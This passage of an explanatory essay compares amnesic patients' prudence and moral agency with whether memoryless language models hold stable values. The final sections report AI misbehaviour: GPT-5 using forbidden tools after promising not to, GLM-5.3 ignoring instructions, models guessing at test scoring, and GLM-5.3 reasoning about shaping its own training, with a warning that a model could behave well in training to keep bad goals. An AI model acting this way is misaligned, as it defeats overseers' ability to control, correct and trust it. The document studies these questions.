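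It is less certain that the patients' shift was normal in size. Rosenbaum and colleagues calculated a roughly 95% chance that the three groups' choices of description were similar, but their method assumed that very large differences were plausible, which favours that conclusion. The average for healthy people also obscures a large difference between countries. Italians chose 8.2 more abstract descriptions for next year than for tomorrow, while Canadians chose only 1.2 more. The hippocampal patients, who came from the Toronto studies, therefore shifted more than healthy people from the same city.

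Five of the ventromedial patients did not show the usual shift in their descriptions, and four did not show the usual shift in confidence. Most of these patients had damage to the frontal pole, the foremost part of the brain, which helps people form and keep intentions. But about a quarter of healthy people did not show the usual shifts either, so the exceptions may reflect ordinary variation. Rosenbaum and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment in which ventromedial patients had trouble orienting themselves towards the future but not towards the past or present. One patient with hippocampal damage did not have this trouble.

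None of this shows that the patients cared about the distant future. Being more confident about tasks because they are a year away is not especially prudent, and it could lead someone to take on too much.

### Do people have to feel the future to act on it?

People with amnesia could understand the future well and still be unmoved by it. Boyer (2008), in *Evolutionary economics of mental time travel?*, suggested that memory helps people decide in two ways. They can predict what is likely to happen by remembering similar cases, and vividly reliving the past or imagining the future gives them an emotional reason to hold back. Boyer thinks this restraint is especially valuable for humans because we depend so much on cooperation. For example, a man tempted to cheat a business partner may know that he would lose the partner's trust, but picturing the partner's face might stop him.

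Ainslie (2007), in *Foresight has to pay off in the present moment*, adds that picturing the future does not change behaviour unless the person also has an incentive in the present to act on it.

The patients' normal discounting is only weak evidence against Boyer's proposal, because a choice between two hypothetical sums is not very tempting. Imagination may matter only when people must resist something they badly want. If so, people with amnesia should give in to food, drink or anger more often than healthy people with similar preferences. If they resisted such temptations equally well over several weeks, that would be strong evidence against the proposal. In the photograph task, patients chose to wait more often than healthy people, but a partly covered landscape is only a mild temptation.

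Boyer's proposal is also about why the ability to imagine the future evolved. That ability might have spread because it made our ancestors less impulsive, even if an adult who loses it today can rely on habits and general knowledge instead.

The philosophers Philip Gerrans and Jeanette Kennett argued in *Neurosentimentalism and moral agency* (2010) that memory and imagination are prerequisites of agency. In *Mental time travel, dynamic evaluation, and moral agency* (2017), they put more weight on emotion. In their view, people decide well by imagining how different futures would feel, and those who cannot do this have less of a self to project into the future. This loss can be partial. Kennett and the philosopher Steve Matthews have applied similar reasoning to the law, suggesting that people who have lost this ability may be less able to form the guilty intentions that many crimes require.

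Gerrans and Kennett (2019), in *Autonoesis and Moral Agency*, illustrate the view with an imaginary judge who has episodic amnesia. Her legal knowledge and reasoning are intact, so she decides similar cases alike even though she cannot remember the earlier ones. But one morning she wakes up in Malaysia and has to ask where her family is. She learns that she decided to divorce, give her money to her children and move abroad. She understands the explanation, but the decision might as well have been someone else's. Gerrans and Kennett doubt that she is a full moral agent.

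She lacks autonoesis, Tulving's term for the feeling that a remembered or imagined experience is one's own. A real patient, R.B., lost this feeling but kept his memories. He could see himself studying with friends in a residence hall, but it was like imagining something another person had described.

The judge is a good example because her discounting could be entirely normal. She might have waited patiently for her pension and still not feel that the retirement was hers. Many healthy people are in a similar position. They have forgotten making decisions that shaped their lives, but accept them because they can still see the point of them. If the judge's values have not changed, the reasons for her move should still make sense to her. Her disadvantage is that she has to trust other people to tell her what those reasons were.

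*Metaethics and Mental Time Travel*, Fileva and Tresan's reply to Gerrans and Kennett's 2010 paper, disputes the clinical evidence. Gerrans and Kennett had cited a woman with amnesia who could no longer work full time. When a clinician asked her to sit in her supervisor's chair and play the supervisor, she sensibly recommended a disability pension. Back in her own chair, she insisted that she would return to work and be fully recovered within a year or two. Gerrans and Kennett took this as a sign that she could not apply what she knew to herself. Fileva and Tresan think it was ordinary wishful thinking, which is plausible, since people with good memories are often more realistic about others than about themselves. Giving the same exercise to healthy people who had recently received bad news would help settle the matter.

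Fileva and Tresan also point to H.M., who had once dreamed of being a neurosurgeon. He explained that he wore glasses, and that blood might spurt onto them and make him harm a patient. He could apparently judge what he himself ought to do by considering what might happen if he did otherwise.

They also argue that even if everyone who lost the ability to imagine the future became a poor agent, this would be a fact about human psychology, and some other kind of agent might manage without that ability. Gerrans and Kennett reply that they would be happy with a conclusion about real humans. The best evidence against this narrower claim would be patients who treat their forgotten decisions as their own, by defending them, regretting them or feeling bound by them. K.C. failed to name any regrets, which gives Gerrans and Kennett some support, though he did expect to be angry with himself over a bad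 gamble.

### Does amnesia weaken the connection to a future self?

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave an influential account of what ties people to their future selves in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He called two stages of a life psychologically connected if they are directly linked, for example by a memory of an experience, an intention later carried out, or a lasting belief, desire or trait. Connectedness comes in degrees and usually weakens over time. A woman of 30 is strongly connected to herself at 31 but perhaps only weakly to herself at 80. Parfit argued that it need not be irrational for her to care less, for this reason, about her 80-year-old self.

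In five studies published in 2010, Daniel Bartels and Lance Rips tested whether people think this way. In the first two, people discounted later benefits less over periods in which they expected to stay more closely connected to their present selves. In the other three, participants made decisions for fictional characters who would go through a life-changing event, and preferred the characters to receive benefits before the event and bear costs after it.

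The following year, Bartels and Oleg Urminsky tried to change how connected people felt to their future selves. Some students close to graduation read that identity changes a great deal at that time of life, and others read that it stays much the same. Those who read about change were more inclined to take a smaller reward sooner than a larger one later. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation, although reading about change might also have made the students less certain of getting the later reward.

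These results suggest that patients would discount steeply if amnesia greatly weakened felt connectedness, but they do not. One explanation is that the connections most relevant to patience are the beliefs, values and goals that Bartels and Rips emphasised, rather than memories. Amnesia can spare all of these. It removes many of Parfit's links of memory and makes intentions harder to carry out, but it need not change a person's character. K.C.'s personality did change after his accident, and his accurate description of himself fitted his new personality rather than his old one. The change must have weakened the connection to his earlier self, but it was not necessarily due to amnesia, because he had damage in many parts of his brain.

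It also matters whether memory creates a connection to the past or only reveals it. Schechtman (2024), in *Personal identity and mental time travel*, raises this question about the popular saying that our memories make us who we are. Perhaps our experiences made us who we are, and memories let us know about them. A woman who became generous because of her grandmother's example is still shaped by that example after forgetting it. On Parfit's account, amnesia destroys some connections, because a memory is itself a link to the past, and hides others that remain.

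Feeling connected may not require detailed memories either. In 2020, Halilova, Donna Rose Addis and Rosenbaum asked H.C. about her personality and social skills in the past, present and future. Healthy people tend to think they have changed more in the last five years than they will in the next five, and they tend to think they are more socially skilled now than they used to be. H.C. showed the same biases. She evidently saw herself as someone who had changed and would keep changing, but this does not show how much she cared about her future self.

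The obvious next step is to give amnesic patients a discounting task and the connectedness questions that Bartels and colleagues used. If the patients felt disconnected from their future selves but still chose to wait for larger rewards, the usual link between connectedness and patience would not hold for them, and some other source of concern, such as habit, would have to explain their choices.

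### Could patients be living on values they acquired earlier?

Patients who became amnesic as adults may have needed episodic memory to acquire their prudence, even if they no longer need it. Hoerl would reject the same claim about understanding time, because he argues that this understanding requires a person to keep having episodic memories throughout life.

People with developmental amnesia provide the best test. One of them, H.C., has no store of detailed memories from before her amnesia, but she discounts later rewards normally, does not describe herself as hedonistic or fatalistic, and organises her social life with a smartphone. This is fairly strong evidence that prudence can develop without normal episodic memory.

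It does not show that prudence could develop with no episodic memory at all. Even a little might be enough to learn that today's choices affect tomorrow, especially if parents and teachers repeat the lesson. Hoerl's argument requires only a few remembered events, so people with developmental amnesia who recollect a little, as Jon seems to, are not counterexamples.

Researchers could instead compare children with different degrees of developmental amnesia. If episodic memory helps children to acquire prudence, those with the most severe amnesia should learn later than the others to wait, save and prepare, even when their general knowledge is normal. If their prudence kept pace with their general knowledge, the amended claim would be much less plausible.

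### Plans and promises

Amnesia disrupts planning more obviously than any other part of prudence. Long-term projects build on earlier work, and a person who forgets yesterday's progress may start again from the beginning. Hoerl writes that people with amnesia can become painfully aware of this. They often try to keep their surroundings exactly the same, which makes daily life manageable but discourages ambition, because any real progress might put them in a setting they no longer recognise. Avoiding change can be prudent for such a person, even though it looks like a lack of interest in the future.

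People with amnesia can also plan around their forgetfulness if they know about it. During a routine examination, the amnesic patient N.A. kept trying to recall a question he had wanted to ask. Eventually he searched his pockets and found a note telling him to ask Dr Squire whether his memory was getting better. He had foreseen that he would forget and had prepared for it. He had probably learned about his condition through constant repetition, as he had learned the names of some of the staff.

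A note like N.A.'s works if the person still wants what it refers to. Promises raise a further problem, because to keep one, a person usually has to regard it as binding on the grounds that they made it. Someone with amnesia can understand this when making the promise, and can write the promise down. A week later, though, the note may be their only evidence that they promised anything, which puts them in much the same position as the judge in Malaysia.

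This suggests a practical test of Gerrans and Kennett's view. Researchers could ask a patient to promise to help with a small chore, and ask a relative to promise to help with a similar one. Once the patient had forgotten both conversations, the researchers would give the patient two notes recording who had promised what. If the patient felt no more obliged to do one chore than the other, the missing sense of ownership would seem to matter a good deal. If the patient did the chore they had promised and left the other to the relative, knowing that the promise was theirs would have been enough to motivate them.

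## Can a language model without lasting memory hold principled values?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that write text in small pieces, calculating at each step which piece should come next. By itself, a model carries nothing from one conversation to the next, but this may not rule out lasting values. K.C. could not recall his past decisions either, yet he weighed later rewards much as healthy people do.

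### What a stateless model keeps

The model's calculations depend on its weights, which are numbers (billions of them in large models) that developers set by training it. Developers first train the model to predict a vast amount of text, most of it written by people. They then adjust the weights further, often through reinforcement learning, which makes responses more likely if they earn a high score. Using the finished model does not change its weights. A stateless model has fixed weights and carries nothing from one conversation to the next.

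A language model is not amnesic within a conversation, because it can use all the text so far, up to a limit. *GLM-5.3*, a page about a Chinese model of that name, describes a test with a limit of a million tokens (words or parts of words). The London patients may have lost track of what they had decided ten dilemmas earlier, but a model that read all 50 in one conversation could still refer to its earlier answers.

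Many chatbots now also have stored memory, meaning that their software saves notes about the user or past conversations and adds them to the text of later conversations. The model's weights stay the same, so these notes work much like the note the amnesic patient N.A. found in his pocket. The argument from amnesia concerns a model without such notes.

### The argument from amnesia

A principled valuer is an agent whose evaluations are stable, apply alike to like cases, respond to reasons and guide its actions. Research on amnesia suggests an argument that a stateless model could be one:

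1. Some people with episodic amnesia evaluate options normally without recalling past events.
2. Their evaluations rest on lasting dispositions and general knowledge.
3. A model's weights could play the same role.
4. Having no record of past conversations therefore does not by itself prevent a model from holding principled values.

The first premise is well supported for choices about delayed money. The support is weaker for moral principles, because the London patients described gut feelings rather than rules, and nobody thoroughly tested H.M.'s reportedly high moral standards.

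The second premise is plausible, but most patients formed their values over decades of ordinary memory, and even H.C., whose amnesia began early in life, may have had a little of it. General knowledge alone is also not enough, since people with ventromedial prefrontal damage have it but often make bad decisions.

The third premise is the most doubtful. A model's weights last and hold a great deal of general knowledge, but they may not hold anything like a disposition to value some things over others. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, stress that models tend to reproduce the most common word patterns in their training text. On this view, a model that condemns cruelty may only be repeating what people usually write about it.

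One reply is that training does more than teach a model to imitate text, because reinforcement learning rewards some kinds of behaviour and not others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A second reply is that researchers have found signs of preferences inside models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a model's internal activity to partly predict how it would rank an outcome, and the predictions were better for larger models. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of a small model. One change made the relative odds of it favouring long-term options over short-term ones about 3.4 times as high. Something inside the model therefore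 influences these choices, whether or not it should be called a value.

People with amnesia also have bodies and feelings, and they live with the results of their choices. Boston's patients enjoyed clear photographs more than covered ones, and Beadle's patients became sad when they heard about a son's death. Their values may depend much more on such feelings than on memory, in which case a language model lacks something that amnesia leaves intact. A defender can reply that the definition of a principled valuer mentions neither bodies nor feelings, though a sceptic will say this makes the definition incomplete.

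The argument therefore removes one objection but doesn't show that models value anything. A chess program can rate positions consistently without remembering earlier games, and few people would say it cares about winning. Researchers can still test whether a model meets the conditions in the definition. Correcting errors is a useful fifth condition, since someone who never revised a mistaken judgment would be stubborn rather than principled.

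| Condition | What it requires | Evidence from people with amnesia or hippocampal damage |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Similar evaluations on different occasions | Repeated testing did not systematically change choices about delayed money |
| Like treatment of like cases | Irrelevant differences leave the verdict unchanged | Patients contradicted themselves about twice as often as healthy people when choosing candy bars |
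| Response to reasons | Relevant differences change the verdict | Patients took account of amounts and delays, but the London patients reported no rules about when a sacrifice was excusable |
| Guidance of action | Evaluations show in behaviour | Most choices were hypothetical, and patients may forget what they meant to do |
| Correction after error | Mistakes change later choices | Most patients did not learn which decks of cards lost money |

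### Are a model's preferences stable?

Researchers often use a model's "preferences" to mean the pattern in its choices, without assuming that it wants anything. Mazeika and colleagues studied these patterns by having 23 models repeatedly choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes produced circular preferences.

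That is lower than the 2.75% that Enkavi and colleagues found in healthy people choosing candy bars, but the comparison is unfair to people. Many of the 500 outcomes differ enormously in importance, while two candy bars may be almost equally appealing. Mazeika and colleagues also combined answers from repeated questions with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent rather than inconsistent. Their result shows that large models' average choices are orderly, but a single answer may be less reliable.

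Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether these preferences stay the same across different kinds of work. Five models chose between pairs drawn from 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task. The overall rankings were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

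The trade-offs between outcomes varied more. For a typical pair of outcomes, the value of one relative to the other differed by a factor of about 2.5 between contexts. The amount of money valued the same as a human life could nearly double. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, when the task was a school essay, preventing an AI from modifying itself ranked above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death might occur. It ranked higher for none of the regions when the task was a news article or a Reddit post, or when there was no task.

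These shifts are too large to dismiss as random variation. In a related experiment on how one model ranked countries, changing the task made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, compared with only 10% for rewording the question. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) similarly reports that several rankings predict a model's choices better than a single ranking.

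A sceptic can conclude that a model has a collection of attitudes from its training text, and that the task determines which one appears. But a speechwriter may also argue for a position they would reject in private. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in what it inferred the user wanted. They also did not give people the same tasks, so it is unclear how much more the models varied than people would.

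There is better evidence of stability in moral judgment. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 20 dilemmas to ten leading models in about 1.35 million separate requests. In one part of the study, the models rated how acceptable each of two courses of action was, and Huang varied the scale and wording. Huang then subtracted one average rating from the other to get a stance between −1 and 1, where a positive number meant the model favoured the course with greater overall benefits. A model's stances on different dilemmas ranged across the whole scale, but its stance on any one dilemma typically varied by only about 0.14 between versions of the question.

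Huang argues that agreement between a model's answers to separate requests must come from a lasting disposition, because the model has no access to its other answers. The same reasoning applies to K.C.'s regular choices about money. But the disposition need not be a principle. Huang notes that the models' training data may well have included these dilemmas, so some models could be repeating a familiar answer. New dilemmas that raise the same moral issues would be a better test.

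### Do models treat like cases alike?

Irrelevant details can strongly affect a model's answers. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with 285 people in the United States on 22 dilemmas. In moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. In a second study with 490 people, all the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", even when a change in the question reversed what "no" meant, a bias that people did not have.

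A model might say no both when asked whether it approves of an action and when asked whether it opposes the action. Counting refusals would make such a model look as if it had a principle against harm. Similarly, a preference for inaction could explain some of the patients' refusals.

Other studies have found similar weaknesses. Oh and Demberg's *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) found that rewording a question usually made little difference, but reordering the options substantially changed the choices of all six models.

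The order of answer options can change what a study seems to show about training. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) examined models trained on different mixtures of opinions. Reversing the order of the options usually reversed the apparent effect of the mixture.

Huang's method separates a model's judgment from these biases. Suppose a model favours a sacrifice 90% of the time when that requires answering "yes", but 50% of the time when it requires answering "no". The sum of the two rates minus 1 estimates the model's stance, here 0.4. The difference between the rates measures the bias, also 0.4.

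When Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered without written reasoning, its bias was −0.91, close to the largest possible. Most of this bias was towards the word "no", and the rest was towards whichever answer came last. GPT-5.6-Luna appeared almost unbiased on the same test, but with neutral labels instead of "yes" and "no", it tended strongly (0.42) to affirm whichever position was in the question, whether approval or opposition.

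Huang found that these biases matter most when a model is nearly undecided. The relationship can be described with a logistic function:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m)/s))

P is the chance of choosing a course, θ is the model's stance, m is the strength of the bias, and s determines how gradually the chance rises with the stance. The formula adds the bias when the wording favours the course and subtracts it otherwise. The table uses an illustrative value of 0.2 for both m and s.

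| Stance | Chance when the wording favours the course | Chance when the wording counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.4 | 95% | 73% |
| 0.8 | 99% | 95% |

Random error could explain many of the hippocampal patients' contradictory choices, but a model's bias is usually in a consistent direction. Researchers can cancel this bias by balancing the wording, and a user can exploit it by choosing wording that produces the desired answer.

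When Huang let the models state their decisions in their own words, the stances they expressed closely matched their ratings (a typical correlation of 0.87). A model with the yes–no bias may therefore still have a settled judgment. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) adds that people are inconsistent too, so what matters is whether models are more inconsistent than people. In Cheung's dilemmas, models were more inconsistent, at least in their responses to yes–no wording.

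### How do models weigh later rewards?

Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various amounts after 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbola, as people's usually do. But they left out models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve, so the result does not apply to models in general.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave language models a standard 27-choice questionnaire and found discount rates below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. If these are daily rates, as is usual for this questionnaire, $100 in 100 days would be worth at least $67 now to the models but about $43 to a typical person. The models' preferences varied with context. One small model became more impatient when it wrote out its reasoning, while a slightly larger one became more patient.

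A stateless language model's answers about delayed rewards are even harder to interpret than amnesic patients' answers about hypothetical money. The model does not spend money or wait a year, so its answers may show only what it has learned about sensible financial choices. They can still show whether the model adjusts its choices when it has a good reason to.

In another test, Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The small model the researchers studied most closely still chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options. Only leading models, including Claude models and GPT-5.4, chose correctly 95% to 100% of the time. Some smaller Claude models seemed to follow a simple rule that failed with longer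 deadlines.

Even directly telling a language model to focus on the future may do little to make it more patient. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reports that most of the models tested did not become suitably more patient when given this instruction, and some, including GPT-4o, became less patient.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering do better on some tests of consistency. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that such models obeyed the rules of expected utility theory more often. But when the researchers told a model to feel mild fear, it never gambled, however good the odds. The model may have treated this as an instruction to act frightened, in which case it was, in a sense, responding to a reason. A model with principled values would also need to judge whether the instruction was a good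 reason to turn down an excellent bet.

### Do these values guide what models do?

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time, so their rankings predicted many of these answers, but far from all. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values models expressed in short decisions and those they expressed in longer arguments.

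Both studies compare one kind of writing with another, while tests in which a model uses software tools come closer to showing how it acts. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, GPT-5 sometimes used forbidden tools after explicitly promising not to. More recently, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in a security firm's tests.

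Lack of memory can't explain why a model breaks a promise that is still in its context. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* offers another explanation by distinguishing between knowing what an action would lead to and giving that knowledge weight when acting. The five people with amygdala damage in South Africa showed a similar gap when they refused to divert the trolley. These cases suggest that even an agent with good knowledge and memory may fail to act on a value.

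It can also be hard to tell why a model behaved well in a test. OpenAI has described models that reason at length about what a test rewards, so their answers may reflect a guess about the scoring. A model's statements about itself are no more reliable. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026), models sometimes said they had no moral preferences, then chose an option when the researchers pressed them.

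### Can a stateless model correct its mistakes?

Losing a record of events leaves existing values intact but makes it easy to repeat new mistakes. When a user points out a language model's mistake, the model can often give a better answer in the same conversation, but the correction is then lost unless software stores it. K.C. had a similar problem in the Iowa Gambling Task. But amnesic patients can still learn some things through repetition, whereas a stateless model's weights do not change no matter how often people correct it.

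Developers can correct a model by retraining it. Some publish documents describing the values and behaviour they intend, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. Researchers have to test whether a model's choices match these documents. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* points out that both documents are provisional. The constitution says it will probably change in important ways, and the Model Spec describes intended behaviour no more than three months ahead. Forethought also argues that the behaviour developers choose now will strongly influence later models, so an early mistake could last.

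A model that prefers to keep its present values may be harder to correct. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models tended to give lower rankings to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. The researchers did not conclude that the models were actively resisting change.

In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research describe something closer to an attempt to influence later values. While reading records of ordinary tests, they noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions might affect training, for example that a harmful action could be reinforced and become more likely in future. Nothing in the tests had mentioned training or future models.

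This reasoning resembles that of a person who avoids a small lie because lying could become a habit, and GLM-5.3 seemed to think that its goals matched what its developers wanted. But Højmark and Newman suspect that the reasoning came from attempts to earn high scores in training. They also warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, preserving those goals to pursue afterwards.

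GLM-5.3 did not need a record of past conversations to reason this way. If its actions became part of later training, they could influence future models even though no model remembered them. A model without lasting memory could therefore help preserve its values, including mistaken ones. People with firm principles also resist some attempts to change their minds, but they change them when shown that they are wrong. To test whether a model does the same, researchers could propose changes to its values, some argued well and some badly, and see whether it resists only the badly argued ones.
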